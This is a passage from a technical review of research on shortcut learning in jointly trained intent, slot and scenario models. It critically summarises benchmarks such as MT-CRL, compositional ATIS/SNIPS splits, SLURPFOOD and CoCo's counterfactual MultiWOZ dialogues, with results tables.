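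This evidence has limits too. Reweighting the pairs also changed how common each label was on its own, and the correction adjusts for both changes. The main results use the best α for each change, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. One combination of tasks, predicting long sleeves with hats as the second task, didn't fit the pattern.

In their ordinary tests, where the correlation between the labels hadn't changed, a network that shared all but its final layers recognised 71.0% of objects in the indoor scenes, compared with 74.9% for a separate network. Joint training can therefore lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to this shortcut, which is why the missing test in the experiment by Hu and colleagues matters.

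### Dividing the encoder into modules

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called Multi-Task Causal Representation Learning, or MT-CRL. It tries to keep different factors apart and let each task use only the ones it needs:

1. **Separate modules.** Several smaller encoders, usually eight, replace the single shared encoder.
2. **Decorrelation.** A penalty discourages the outputs of different modules from being correlated, so that each module represents something different.
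3. **Sparse routing.** Each task learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every module. One penalty pushes these weights towards zero, while another stops all the tasks from crowding into a few modules.
4. **Invariance.** For each routing weight, the method calculates how a small increase would affect the loss on two or more sets of data. A penalty applies when the answers differ, as they would for a module that helps only while the old correlation holds.

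The invariance penalty is the part aimed most directly at changing correlations. It needs data in which the correlation changes, and Hu and colleagues used the training and validation sets for this. If all of a developer's examples contain the same pairing, there is no change for the penalty to detect.

They tested the method on Multi-MNIST and four real-world datasets. MovieLens contains film ratings, with each genre as a task. Taskonomy and NYUv2 contain indoor scenes, and CityScape contains street scenes. The table shows relative improvements over ordinary joint training, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% would count as 5%.

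| Dataset | Separate training | PCGrad | MT-CRL without invariance | Full MT-CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | +3.3% | +4.5% | +5.9% | +8.1% |
| MovieLens | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +1.1% |
| Taskonomy | −2.5% | +3.1% | +3.2% | +7.1% |
| CityScape | −2.4% | +2.1% | +1.5% | +2.8% |
| NYUv2 | −12.2% | +7.4% | +4.3% | +8.2% |
| Average | −2.7% | +3.5% | +3.0% | +5.5% |

The full MT-CRL method was best on every dataset, but its average gain of 5.5% doesn't measure how much shortcut learning it removed. PCGrad gained 3.5% without addressing spurious correlations, since it only stops the tasks from pulling the shared layers in opposing directions during training. The invariance penalty accounts for 2.5 percentage points of MT-CRL's gain.

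The results for separate training are evidence against a broad reading of the argument. Separate models did worse than ordinary joint ones on three of the five datasets, even though the test images came from different buildings, cities or kinds of room. NYUv2, where they did worst, has only 1,449 images, so the extra labels in joint training may have made up for the lack of data. DIET's gain on entities may have a similar cause. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets don't record how the correlation between tasks changes, so the test splits could only imitate such a change.

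They did find one suggestive case in the film data. Without MT-CRL, one module helped to predict ratings of children's films in the training set but made predictions worse on the validation set. Its most influential title words included "strip" and "die". They guess that "club" linked these words to children's films, because it appears in the titles of some children's films and also alongside those words in the titles of crime and war films. With MT-CRL, the module assigned to children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle".

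Later methods also try to keep features separate. *MIMM-X* (2025), designed for medical images, predicts the main label and the known spurious factors from separate parts of one vector, then reduces the information those parts share. Joint prediction is part of this remedy because the extra labels identify the information to isolate. Hu and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their modules but found that training was unstable and the results were no better.

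*ORCA* (2025) studies recommendation systems that predict whether a user will click on something and how long the user will stay. It gives extra weight to examples where the click prediction is accurate but the time prediction is not, on the hypothesis that the click task has skewed the time prediction. The time prediction could also be wrong in these examples because time is harder to predict.

Separating only the last few layers may not be enough. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning was spread throughout image networks. Early layers mostly contributed by representing spurious features, and later layers by losing relevant features.

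### When joint training reduces shortcuts

There is also good evidence that joint training can make a model less dependent on shortcuts. For example, *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions, spurious signals that vary across tasks can help a model separate the underlying factors.

Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, measured the effect by worst-group accuracy. They grouped examples by correct label and spurious attribute, so that waterbirds on land formed one group, and took the lowest accuracy of any group. A model that relies on the background can do well on average and still fail badly in the worst group.

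Their synthetic experiment closely matches the setting of the two-task theorem. Each example has a relevant feature and an irrelevant one, and the irrelevant feature matches the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples, so the correlation is again 0.9. The irrelevant feature is also less noisy, which makes the model more likely to rely on it. The second task is to reconstruct both features from copies with added noise.

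| Training | Worst-group accuracy, restricted shared layer | Worst-group accuracy, unrestricted shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Both tasks | 94.0% | 0% |

Adding reconstruction as a second task nearly solved the shortcut problem when the shared layer's weights were limited, but made it as bad as possible when they were not. Reconstruction favors features that vary more, and here the relevant feature varies more. With the limit, the layer can't carry both features, so it keeps the relevant one and the main task has to use it. Without the limit, the layer can carry both, and the main task can rely on the irrelevant one.

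The results were more modest on real data, where Kulkarni and colleagues trained models to classify images or text while also filling in hidden parts of the input, much as DIET does with masked words. Plain joint training left worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds images at 80.1%, but raised it from 51.6% to 58.3% on a sample of online comments labelled for toxicity. With a penalty that limited the shared layer, worst-group accuracy was 83.3% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on the comments. The standard deviations ranged from 3.4 to 6.6 points, so the individual differences are uncertain.

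The approach also depended on pretraining. When Kulkarni and colleagues started from an untrained network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 4.5% with the main task alone and 1.7% with both tasks and the penalty. They suggest that the network couldn't learn to fill in images well enough from such a small dataset, so the second task gave it little guidance.

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, found that neither joint nor separate training was consistently better on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. They froze encoders trained on clean images, retrained only the final predictors on corrupted ones and compared the drop in performance. The result depended on the task, the network and the dataset. With one network on street scenes, joint training did better on average when the two losses were simply added, but separate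 training did better against four of five other ways of combining the tasks. Blur and noise don't change how labels are correlated, so this tests general robustness, not the shortcut that Hu and colleagues describe.

The clearest evidence from language tasks comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), which studied natural language inference and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. In both training sets, sentence pairs that share most of their words usually have a positive label.

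The HANS and PAWS test sets break this pattern. In HANS, for example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists. Tu and colleagues trained models either on one dataset alone or jointly with others. In joint training, the inference model's extra data came from both tasks, while the question model's came only from the inference task.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint |
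|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HANS (inference) | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| BERT | PAWS (same meaning) | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa | HANS (inference) | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| RoBERTa | PAWS (same meaning) | 42.6% | 51.7% |

Joint training produced significant gains in three of the four comparisons and changed accuracy on the ordinary tests by no more than a point. It didn't help RoBERTa on HANS, perhaps because RoBERTa already generalised well there. Even the improved PAWS scores are close to chance.

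Tu and colleagues traced the gain to a few exceptions in the training data. They removed 228 pairs that used exactly the same words but had different meanings, out of about 364,000 pairs in the question dataset. The joint BERT model's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the separate model's 36.1%. Removing the same number of random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Joint training had helped the model learn from the exceptions, but it gave little benefit without them.

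The HANS results fit this explanation. Of the 727 exceptions in the inference training data, 85% were of one type, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. Joint training raised BERT's accuracy on that type from 75.8% to 89.5%, but raised it by less than three percentage points on each of the other two types.

These results don't contradict the experiment by Hu and colleagues, because the training data had a different structure. In the work by Tu and colleagues, each example had a label for only one task, so the second task added new sentences without adding correlated labels. In an intent and entity dataset, as in Multi-MNIST, every example has labels for both tasks. Joint training may still help when a pairing between an entity and an intent has some exceptions, such as a date that appears with several intents. The pairing of game_name and play_game in the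 NLU-Benchmark has no exceptions for the model to learn from.

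## ATIS, SNIPS and SLURP with label combinations held out

Hu and colleagues changed the correlation between two tasks, but they used tasks such as reading digits. Other researchers have run similar tests on real requests by re-splitting existing dialogue datasets so that familiar labels appear in new combinations. None of them held out a pairing of an intent with an entity type, so their results are only indirectly relevant to the "play chess" problem. The results show how much a jointly trained model's performance can drop when label combinations change, and that the cause of the drop is hard to identify.

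### Holding out combinations of slots

A person who has learned what "from atlanta" means in one request and "to boston" in another can understand both in the same request. Ray, Shen and Jin (2023), in *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding*, tested whether a joint BERT model can do the same. They re-split ATIS and SNIPS in two steps:

1. They removed every training utterance whose set of slot types also occurs in the test set. Utterances with a single slot stayed, because the model needs them to learn what each slot means.
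2. They looked for slot values in the test set that the model wouldn't have seen in training, and replaced each with a random training value of the same type. An unfamiliar city name therefore couldn't cause a mistake.

They also built a length split, whose training set contains only utterances with at most two slots. The test set keeps only slot combinations absent from training, and most of its utterances have more than two slots.

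For each split, Ray and colleagues trained the model once on the full training set and once on the reduced one, then tested both versions on the same utterances. The arrows run from the full set to the reduced set.

| Split | Training utterances | Test utterances | Slot F1 | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, new combinations | 4,978 → 1,229 | 496 | 98.83 → 97.46 | 98.39 → 97.72 |
| SNIPS, new combinations | 13,784 → 1,939 | 600 | 97.17 → 94.11 | 98.67 → 97.17 |
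| ATIS, length | 4,978 → 1,494 | 163 | 97.97 → 90.30 | 99.39 → 96.32 |
| SNIPS, length | 13,784 → 7,107 | 253 | 97.51 → 92.29 | 99.62 → 99.13 |

Slot F1 fell by 1.4 points on ATIS and 3.1 on SNIPS with new label combinations, and by 7.7 and 5.2 points on the length split. Intent accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The largest intent drop, on the ATIS length split, amounts to about five utterances.

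The small drop on ATIS may be due more to the split than to the model. Ray and colleagues describe removing only exact matches. If a test request has just an origin and a destination, a training request with an origin, a destination and a departure day can stay, so the model still sees the two city slots together. The reduced ATIS training set has 661 distinct combinations in 1,229 utterances, which suggests that many pairs of slots survived. Ray and colleagues attribute the larger drop on SNIPS to its training set having only 406 combinations.

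The length split contains a stricter test of new pairs. Its training utterances have no more than two slots, so a pair that doesn't occur there as an exact match doesn't occur at all. Some test utterances also have just two slots, which makes the pair new but the number of slots familiar. Ray and colleagues break down slot F1 by the number of slots:

| Slots in the test utterance | ATIS | SNIPS |
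|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 89.35 | 93.26 |
| 4 | 93.56 | 93.56 |
| 5 | 91.34 | 93.02 |
| 6 | 95.77 | 91.49 |
| 7 | 92.86 | – |

On ATIS, the shortest utterances have by far the lowest score. If length were the problem, scores should fall as slots are added, so this looks like trouble with new pairs. But the groups are small. A score of 76.0 could come from as few as 13 utterances, with 19 of their 26 slots labelled correctly and five wrong labels. On SNIPS, the model made no mistakes on two-slot utterances.

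### The effect of a smaller training set

Removing combinations also removed most of the training data. The new-combination split keeps about a quarter of the training set for ATIS and a seventh for SNIPS. A model with less data would probably do worse even if it had seen every combination in training.

*Simple is Better! Lightweight Data Augmentation for Low Resource Slot Filling* (Louvan and Magnini, 2020) suggests that this effect can be large. Louvan and Magnini trained a joint BERT model on a tenth of each dataset, about 400 utterances for ATIS and 1,300 for SNIPS. Its slot F1 on the ordinary test sets was 89.39 for ATIS and 89.17 for SNIPS, compared with 98.25 and 96.57 for the model that Ray and colleagues trained on all the data. This gap overstates the effect of data size on the new splits, because Louvan and Magnini used even smaller training sets than those splits and left unfamiliar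 slot values in the test. Still, the gap is several times larger than the drops that Ray and colleagues found for new combinations.

However, the model scored 1.8 points lower on the SNIPS length split than on the new-combination split, even though the length split kept more than three times as many training utterances. The two test sets seem about equally hard, since the model trained on the full data scored 97.2 on one and 97.5 on the other. The content of the training examples must therefore have mattered as well as their number.

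Training the same model on a random sample of 1,939 SNIPS utterances and running the same test would have separated the two effects. Ray and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the 3.1-point drop is best read as an upper limit on the effect of new combinations in that split.

### "Play rock from the eighties"

Ray and colleagues blame the drops on "spurious slot correlations", meaning that the model uses one slot to recognise another. Their evidence comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer updates each word's vector using a weighted mixture of information from all the words. The weights show how much each word contributed.

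In "play rock from the eighties", "rock" is a genre and "eighties" is a year. A person would see "play" as the obvious sign that "rock" means music, but in the model's last layer, "rock" drew more on "eighties" than on "play". Ray and colleagues say this "could indicate" that the model had learned a spurious correlation. If genres often appear with years in the training data, a model that relies on the year may miss a genre that appears with some other slot.

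The example fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. By the last layer, the vector for "eighties" contains information from the rest of the sentence, possibly including "play". A large weight also doesn't show that the label depends on that word. A direct test would be to change the request to "play rock in the kitchen" and check whether "rock" keeps its label, but Ray and colleagues report no such test.

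It is also debatable whether the year is a spurious cue. "Rock" can mean a stone, and a mention of the eighties makes the musical sense more likely. Ray and colleagues include "rock" among the words that help identify "eighties" as a year, so they accept that one slot can be legitimate evidence for another.

### Rewarding different patterns of attention

Their compositional loss encourages the model to use different words to identify different slots. It adds two terms to the usual joint loss:

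L = L_intent + λ₁ L_slot − λ₂ L_pair − λ₃ L_self

L_pair measures how much the attention weights differ between two words with different slot labels. The minus sign means that training rewards a larger difference. The model could achieve this trivially by making every word attend only to itself, so L_self rewards attention to other words. Ray and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 0.01 and λ₃ to 0.1.

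The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For attention weights P and Q, it is the sum over all words w of P(w) × log( P(w) / Q(w) ). These invented weights cover only three words:

| Attention from | play | rock | eighties | Divergence from the "eighties" row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eighties" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| "rock", before | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| "rock", after | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.29 |

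Shifting the attention of "rock" from "eighties" to "play" raises the divergence from 0.10 to 1.29, which lowers the loss slightly. (The published formula for L_self is infinite unless a word attends only to itself, so the software presumably uses a variant.)

Their other remedy, paired training, changes the data. It uses a full stop to join two training utterances that share an intent but no slots, as in "show flights to boston. find flights from atlanta". The model then sees longer inputs and new slot combinations, possibly including some held out for the test.

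The table shows slot F1 for each remedy alone and for both together.

| Training | ATIS, new combinations | SNIPS, new combinations | ATIS, length | SNIPS, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint BERT | 97.46 | 94.11 | 90.30 | 92.29 |
| Compositional loss | 97.78 | 95.13 | 91.82 | 92.11 |
| Paired training | 97.81 | 95.05 | 94.25 | 95.61 |
| Both | 98.10 | 95.37 | 94.93 | 95.63 |
| Joint BERT, full training set | 98.83 | 97.17 | 97.97 | 97.51 |

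Paired training produced most of the improvement on the length splits. Adding the compositional loss gained another 0.7 points on ATIS and almost nothing on SNIPS. On new label combinations, the compositional loss helped about as much as paired training, but it recovered only a third of the drop on SNIPS.

The evidence that misplaced attention was the main problem is weak. Ray and colleagues also tried a version of BERT that gives less weight to words far away in the sentence's grammatical structure, but it gained less than 0.2 points on new combinations. Their attention map for the improved model shows "rock" drawing more on "play", but the compositional loss directly rewards such changes, so the map can't show that they caused the better scores.

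The two remedies together raised slot F1 by only 0.2 points on the ordinary ATIS test set and 0.3 on the ordinary SNIPS test set. They gained more than three points on each length split, but a developer who looked only at the ordinary tests would have had little reason to adopt them.

Neither remedy addresses pairings between intents and slots. Paired training joins only requests with the same intent, so a slot that occurred with only one intent still does. For example, joining two play_game requests would never put a game_name in a purchase request. Ray and colleagues did not train a separate slot tagger, so we can't tell from their results whether joint training made the drops larger.

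### New phrasing with the same labels

Requests with new slot combinations usually also contain new phrasing, which can lower scores by itself. Broscheit, Do and Gaspers (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding*, measured the effect of new phrasing on four datasets, including ATIS and SNIPS. They grouped utterances with similar wording around their slots, such as "between [city] and [city]", and moved whole groups into the test set. They skipped any group that would have upset the balance of labels between the training and test sets.

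A joint BERT model's slot F1 was up to five points lower on these test sets than on validation examples drawn the same way as the training data. Intent accuracy usually fell less. Unfamiliar phrasing around the slots reduced performance more than unfamiliar slot values did, probably because a model can recognise an unknown artist after "please play" but gets fewer clues from a phrase it doesn't know.

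Five points is more than the drop Ray and colleagues found for new slot combinations and about the same as their drop on the SNIPS length split. A drop on a re-split dataset therefore doesn't show that the model relied on label pairings. Replacing the slot values, as Ray and colleagues did, removes unfamiliar names but leaves unfamiliar phrasing.

Broscheit and colleagues also found that new phrasing caused a smaller drop when 2–3% of the training data came from the held-out groups. This resembles the result from Tu and colleagues, whose joint models learned from a handful of exceptions.

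### New pairings of scenario and action

SLURP suits tests of label pairings because each intent combines a scenario, such as calendar, with an action, such as creating an entry. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding* (2024), Porjazovski, Moisio and Kurimo used these labels to build SLURPFOOD, a set of new splits of SLURP. In one split, scenarios and actions have roughly the same frequencies in training and test, but their combinations differ.

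To compare the frequencies, they used the Chernoff coefficient:

C = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of label k in the two sets. C is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the sets have no labels in common. Suppose half the training set is requests to delete calendar entries and half is questions about shopping lists. Half the test set is questions about the calendar and half is requests to delete items from lists. C is then 1 for both scenarios and actions, but 0 for intents.

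Porjazovski and colleagues used an algorithm to split SLURP so that, as far as possible, the label combinations in the test set did not appear in training. They also made a comparison split in which the test combinations are familiar from training.

| Split | C for actions | C for scenarios | C for intents | Scenario F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 80.9 |
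| New combinations | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 61.1 |

They set α to 0.5 for actions and scenarios but to 0.1 for intents, so the intent score depends more on whether an intent occurs in training than on how often. A score of 0.39 therefore means that many test utterances had an intent missing from training, although the two sets still shared 41 intents.

Porjazovski and colleagues trained WavLM, a speech encoder pretrained on recordings, to predict only the scenario, directly from the audio. Its score fell by 19.8 points on the new combinations, far more than any drop that Ray and colleagues measured.

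A shortcut could produce such a drop. If most deletion requests concern the calendar, a model can learn to associate "delete" with the calendar scenario and then mislabel "delete milk from my shopping list". The model never saw action labels, so it could only have learned this from the sound of the requests. A separately trained entity tagger can learn a shortcut from wording in the same way.

Other differences could explain part of the drop. A new combination of scenario and action is also a new kind of request, with its own vocabulary. The scenario frequencies changed too. With only two scenarios, a change from an even split in training to 95% and 5% in the test would give a C of 0.85, so a C of 0.84 allows a considerable shift. The two scores also seem to come from different test utterances, because Porjazovski and colleagues divided the data again to make the comparison split.

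### Unseen actions, double requests and distant microphones

SLURPFOOD has three other pairs of splits, two of which use the same test utterances in both splits. To test how a model handles unseen actions, Porjazovski and colleagues removed every test intent from the training data. A model might learn the play scenario from "launch super mario" and then have to recognise it in a request for the next episode of a podcast. For comparison, they replaced half of the training data with utterances with the test intents, while keeping the scenario frequencies the same. Scenario F1 was 85.6 with the familiar intents and 52.7 without them. The 32.9-point gap can't come from a harder test set or a different mix of scenarios. But nearly all the test actions were new, so the gap measures how well the model handles unfamiliar requests rather than new combinations of familiar labels.

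The double requests isolate combinations better. Each example joins two utterances with the same scenario but different actions, and the model has to predict the shared scenario. In the hard version, no pair of actions from the test set occurs in training, although most of the individual actions do. The score fell by 6.3 points, from 88.9 to 82.6. This drop is much smaller than the others, presumably because the model had been trained on most of the individual actions.

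The last pair varies the microphone and keeps the labels the same. A model trained on headset recordings scored 85.4 on new headset recordings and 69.9 on recordings made from a distance by the same speakers. This drop of 15.5 points is almost as large as the drop from changing the label combinations, so this model is fragile in ways unrelated to label pairings.

### Attribution to stop words

Porjazovski and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to look for the cause of the failures. This method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. It moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up each part's effect on the model's score. They matched the audio to the words and recorded the most influential word in each utterance, which was often a stop word (a very common word such as "a" or "the").

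They suggest that the model had learned sentence patterns instead of meanings. That would be a shortcut, since "the" doesn't indicate whether a request concerns music or email. But stop words are so frequent that they could often rank highest by chance, as with the influential words that Du and colleagues found. Comparing the counts with how often each word occurs would help, as would silencing "the" in the recordings to see whether the predictions change.

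On the new combinations, the words that most influenced correct predictions were more often relevant ones, such as "calendar", "song" and "lights", though not for email or transport. Porjazovski and colleagues take this to mean that the harder split forces the model to use meaningful words, but they describe their explanations as tentative and not conclusively tested. The result could also be a selection effect, because when familiar patterns no longer help, the model is most likely to get a request right if it contains an obvious word like "calendar".

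### Two remedies with mixed results

The first change, called TOPK, affects only training. The model normally learns from the average loss over a batch of ten examples, but TOPK averages only the two largest losses, so training concentrates on the hardest examples. The second change, segmented processing, divides a recording into overlapping segments, averages the vectors within each segment, and then combines the averages. The table shows scenario F1 on the hard version of each split.

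| What is new in the test | Ordinary training | TOPK | Segmented processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 52.7 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| Combinations of scenario and action | 61.1 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Pairs of actions in a double request | 82.6 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| Distance from the microphone | 69.9 | 63.7 | 69.2 |

Both remedies clearly helped with double requests, where TOPK recovered about three-quarters of the drop. The gains on unseen actions are within the margin of error, and neither remedy helped with new combinations of scenario and action. TOPK made the microphone problem worse. Porjazovski and colleagues suggest that the hardest headset recordings were hard for reasons other than their sound, so concentrating on them did not help the model learn about distant speech.

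TOPK had looked more reliable in Broscheit and colleagues' work. Across 16 tests on SNIPS and another dataset, it was sometimes significantly better than ordinary training and never significantly worse. Those tests used text with changed phrasing or slot values. A remedy that works for one kind of change may fail for another, so a developer would need to test it on the change they expect.

### New pairs of intents

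A more recent benchmark avoids shrinking the training set by testing one trained model on both familiar and new combinations. Nandy (2026), in *Known Intents, New Combinations*, generated requests from templates for ten intents, such as playing music and cancelling a meeting. Nandy used 27 of the 45 possible pairs of intents in training, along with single requests, and kept the other 18 for testing.

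Two of the models, a small network trained from scratch and a very small version of BERT, read the whole utterance at once. A third system, ClauseCompose, learns only from single requests. It cuts an utterance at joining words such as "and then" and classifies each piece separately. Each score is the percentage of utterances for which a system found exactly the right set of intents.

| Test | Small network | Tiny BERT | ClauseCompose |
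|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| New pairs | 81.4 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| New pairs, new joining words | 55.7 | 77.6 | 93.9 |
| New pairs, longer and noisier requests | 18.8 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| New pairs, new phrasing of each request | 15.5 | 11.0 | 49.8 |
| Three intents, new joining words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 |

The top two rows show most clearly how much performance drops on new combinations, because the model, templates and joining words are the same for new and familiar pairs. The small network lost 18.6 points and Tiny BERT lost 8.5. Tiny BERT's loss is much less certain, because its scores on new pairs varied by 10.4 points across three training runs.

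The zero scores on utterances with three intents add little evidence about pairings, because both whole-utterance models first predict the number of intents and no training example had three. TFMN failed on BlendSNIPS for a similar reason. New phrasing again lowered scores more than new pairs did, taking tiny BERT from 91.5 to 11.0.

Nandy also wrote 240 two-part requests by hand in the style of SNIPS. On pairs absent from training, ClauseCompose scored 97.5, the small network 41.3, and tiny BERT 16.7. The hand-written set is small, and neither it nor the main benchmark includes slots.

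ClauseCompose can't learn which intents go together because none of its training examples contain two intents. This helps when the pairs change, but the model also scored about five points lower than the others on familiar pairs. Nandy chose the training pairs at random, so they contained no useful information about what people tend to ask for together. Real users' requests do follow patterns, so ignoring the pairings could lower accuracy more with them.

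## MultiWOZ dialogues rewritten with different slots

*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020), short for "controllable counterfactuals", keeps the MultiWOZ training set whole and changes the test. It uses a language model to write new user turns, some of them with slots that rarely occur together in the training data. Re-splitting a dataset, by contrast, only rearranges requests people have already made, and it often leaves less data for training.

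The task is dialogue state tracking. After each user turn, a model called a tracker lists every slot and value the user has specified so far. The rest of the system uses this list to search a database or make a booking.

Suppose a user asks for a restaurant in the centre, then adds that it should serve British food and that the table is for 18:00. After the second turn, the correct list is area = centre, food = British and book time = 18:00. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns for which the whole list is correct. Longer lists are harder to get right. A tracker that gets each slot right 95% of the time, independently, gets 86% of three-slot lists and 81% of four-slot lists right.

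### Party size and type of food

Li and colleagues counted how often users mention other slots in the same turn as the number of people at a restaurant. The table gives each slot's share of these pairings.

| Mentioned with the number of people | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| Day | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| Restaurant name | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Type of food | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Area | 1.9% | 2.7% |
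| Price range | 1.5% | 2.4% |

These shares set an upper limit on P(food | number of people), though they don't equal it, because one turn can contain several pairings. Time makes up 39.2% of the pairings and counts at most once per turn, so a turn with a party size has on average at most 1/0.392 = 2.55 of the other slots. P(food | number of people) is therefore at most 2.1% × 2.55, or about 5%.

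People in these conversations rarely mention food and party size in the same turn, probably because they choose a restaurant first and give the booking details later. Yet "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" is an ordinary request. A tracker could learn that turns with a party size don't mention food, and this would barely lower its score on the original test set.

The values overlap too. For names and places, between 95.6% and 99.5% of the values in the test set also appear in training.

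### How CoCo rewrites a turn

1. **Train a writer.** Li and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, to write a user's turn from the system's previous turn and a list of slots and values to express.
2. **Change the list.** CoCo can drop slots, change their values and add new slots, in that order. One dictionary supplies the values and another determines which slots it may add.
3. **Write candidates.** The language model produces several versions of the new turn.
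4. **Filter them.** One filter rejects any version that leaves out a required value. The other, a classifier built on BERT, rejects versions that mention a slot not on the list.
5. **Update the labels.** The new slots and values are added to those from earlier turns to give the correct answer.

In an example from Li and colleagues, CoCo starts with British food at 18:00. It drops the time, changes British to Chinese and adds a party of two. In one candidate, the user asks for a Chinese restaurant but leaves out the party size, so the first filter rejects it. In another, the user asks for a table for two at 18:00, and the classifier rejects it because CoCo dropped the time. In a third, the user asks only for a table for two at a Chinese restaurant, and it passes both checks.

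Li and colleagues suggest that the model that rewrites the dialogues may add unwanted times because party sizes and times so often appear together in its training data. If so, the model has learned the kind of shortcut the test is meant to find.

When every candidate fails, a version called CoCo+ keeps the original sentence and replaces only its values. This may happen often. In *Controllable User Dialogue Act Augmentation for Dialogue State Tracking*, Lai, Hsu and colleagues (2022) report that CoCo succeeded 57% of the time when they used it to create training data. If the rate is similar on the test set, about four in ten rewritten turns in CoCo+ would have new values but no new combination of slots.

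### From 49.4% to 18.6%

Li and colleagues tested three trackers. TRADE, from 2019, generates the value of each slot and can copy words from the conversation. SimpleTOD, from 2020, is a fine-tuned GPT-2 that generates the whole list of slots and values as text. TripPy, also from 2020, is built on BERT and mostly copies values from the conversation or from its earlier predictions.

TRADE dropped the most, from 49.4% on the original test to 18.6% on CoCo+ in its "rare" setting, which adds slots that rarely appear with the ones already there. TripPy dropped the least, from 61.3% to 35.5%. When Lai and colleagues repeated the test, TRADE fell by 27 points, TripPy by 29 and SimpleTOD by 30, so TripPy's smaller loss may not be reliable. In *Counterfactual Matters*, Huang (2021) reports that a tracker that generates its answers dropped even more, from 50.91% to 16.27%, on another set of counterfactual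 MultiWOZ dialogues.

TRADE's score of 18.6% overstates how well it did on the rewritten turns. CoCo doesn't change a turn if the user adds no new information, and TRADE's correct answers on those turns account for 13.8 points of the score. On all the other turns, TRADE lost almost nine in ten of its correct answers, and their share of the score fell from 35.6 points to 4.8.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also paraphrased the user's turns by translating them into German and back. This changed the wording but not the slots or values, and no tracker lost more than about two points.

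However, translating a sentence into another language and back usually changes it only slightly. *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) used paraphrases that replaced 74% of the words. TripPy got 62.3% of the original turns right, but only 36.2% right in both versions. The paraphrases therefore turned 26% of its answers from right to wrong, close to its 25.8-point drop on CoCo+. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the paraphrases may also have turned some wrong answers into right ones.

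CoCo generates entire new sentences, so part of its effect could come from unfamiliar wording. Testing trackers on new sentences that keep the original slots and values would control for this. Li and colleagues generated some of these sentences for people to rate, but report no tracker scores on them. Cho and colleagues left CoCo out of their own set of tests because they found its changes hard to separate from paraphrasing and unfamiliar names.

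### New values and new combinations

Replacing only the values, while keeping the slots in each turn the same, lowered accuracy by up to 11.8 points when the new values were in the original test set but not in training. Values from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotel names from Wikipedia, lowered it by about 10 more points. New values alone therefore probably explain most of TRADE's 30.8-point drop.

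Li and colleagues also turned off CoCo's operations one at a time. A higher score means an easier test.

| Operations used | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, change and add | 26.2 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| No dropping | 25.7 | 31.1 | 42.1 |
| No changing of values | 34.1 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| No adding of slots | 30.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |

Changed values hurt TRADE and SimpleTOD about twice as much as added slots did. Added slots hurt TripPy more, which makes sense because it copies values and so depends less on having seen them before.

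Adding a slot creates a new combination, but it also lengthens the list of slot values the tracker must get exactly right, and it usually introduces an unfamiliar value. So even a tracker that used no shortcut would lose some accuracy.

A better comparison is between common and rare combinations, because CoCo adds slots in both cases. All three trackers did worse as the combinations became rarer, which is the best evidence in the paper that combinations matter. But CoCo often adds the name of a hotel or restaurant when it uses the list of permitted slots for rare combinations, and never when it uses the list for common ones. These names come from outside MultiWOZ, so the rare turns also contain more unfamiliar names. Testing rare combinations with familiar values would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues don't report that test.

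CoCo's rewrites don't change which slots go with which intent. As Lai and colleagues point out, CoCo keeps each turn's domain and what the user is doing in it, such as informing or confirming. Like the re-split datasets, it tests whether trackers depend on which slots occur together.

### Human ratings of the new turns

The trackers' mistakes would mean little if CoCo's labels were often wrong, so three people with a background in language processing rated 100 original turns and their CoCo versions, with the majority deciding.

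| Turns | Sounds human | Matches its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 85% |
| Rewritten, same slots and values | 90% | 91% |
| Common combinations | 90% | 99% |
| Any sensible combination | 79% | 98% |
| Rare combinations | 82% | 96% |

Wrong labels can't explain the drop, since the turns with rare combinations matched their labels more often than the original turns did. MultiWOZ has many annotation errors. The turns with rare combinations sounded slightly less natural, but a difference of five turns in 100 could be chance. The raters didn't judge the sentences in which CoCo+ had only replaced the values, although the test behind the 18.6% figure includes them.

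### Training on rewritten turns

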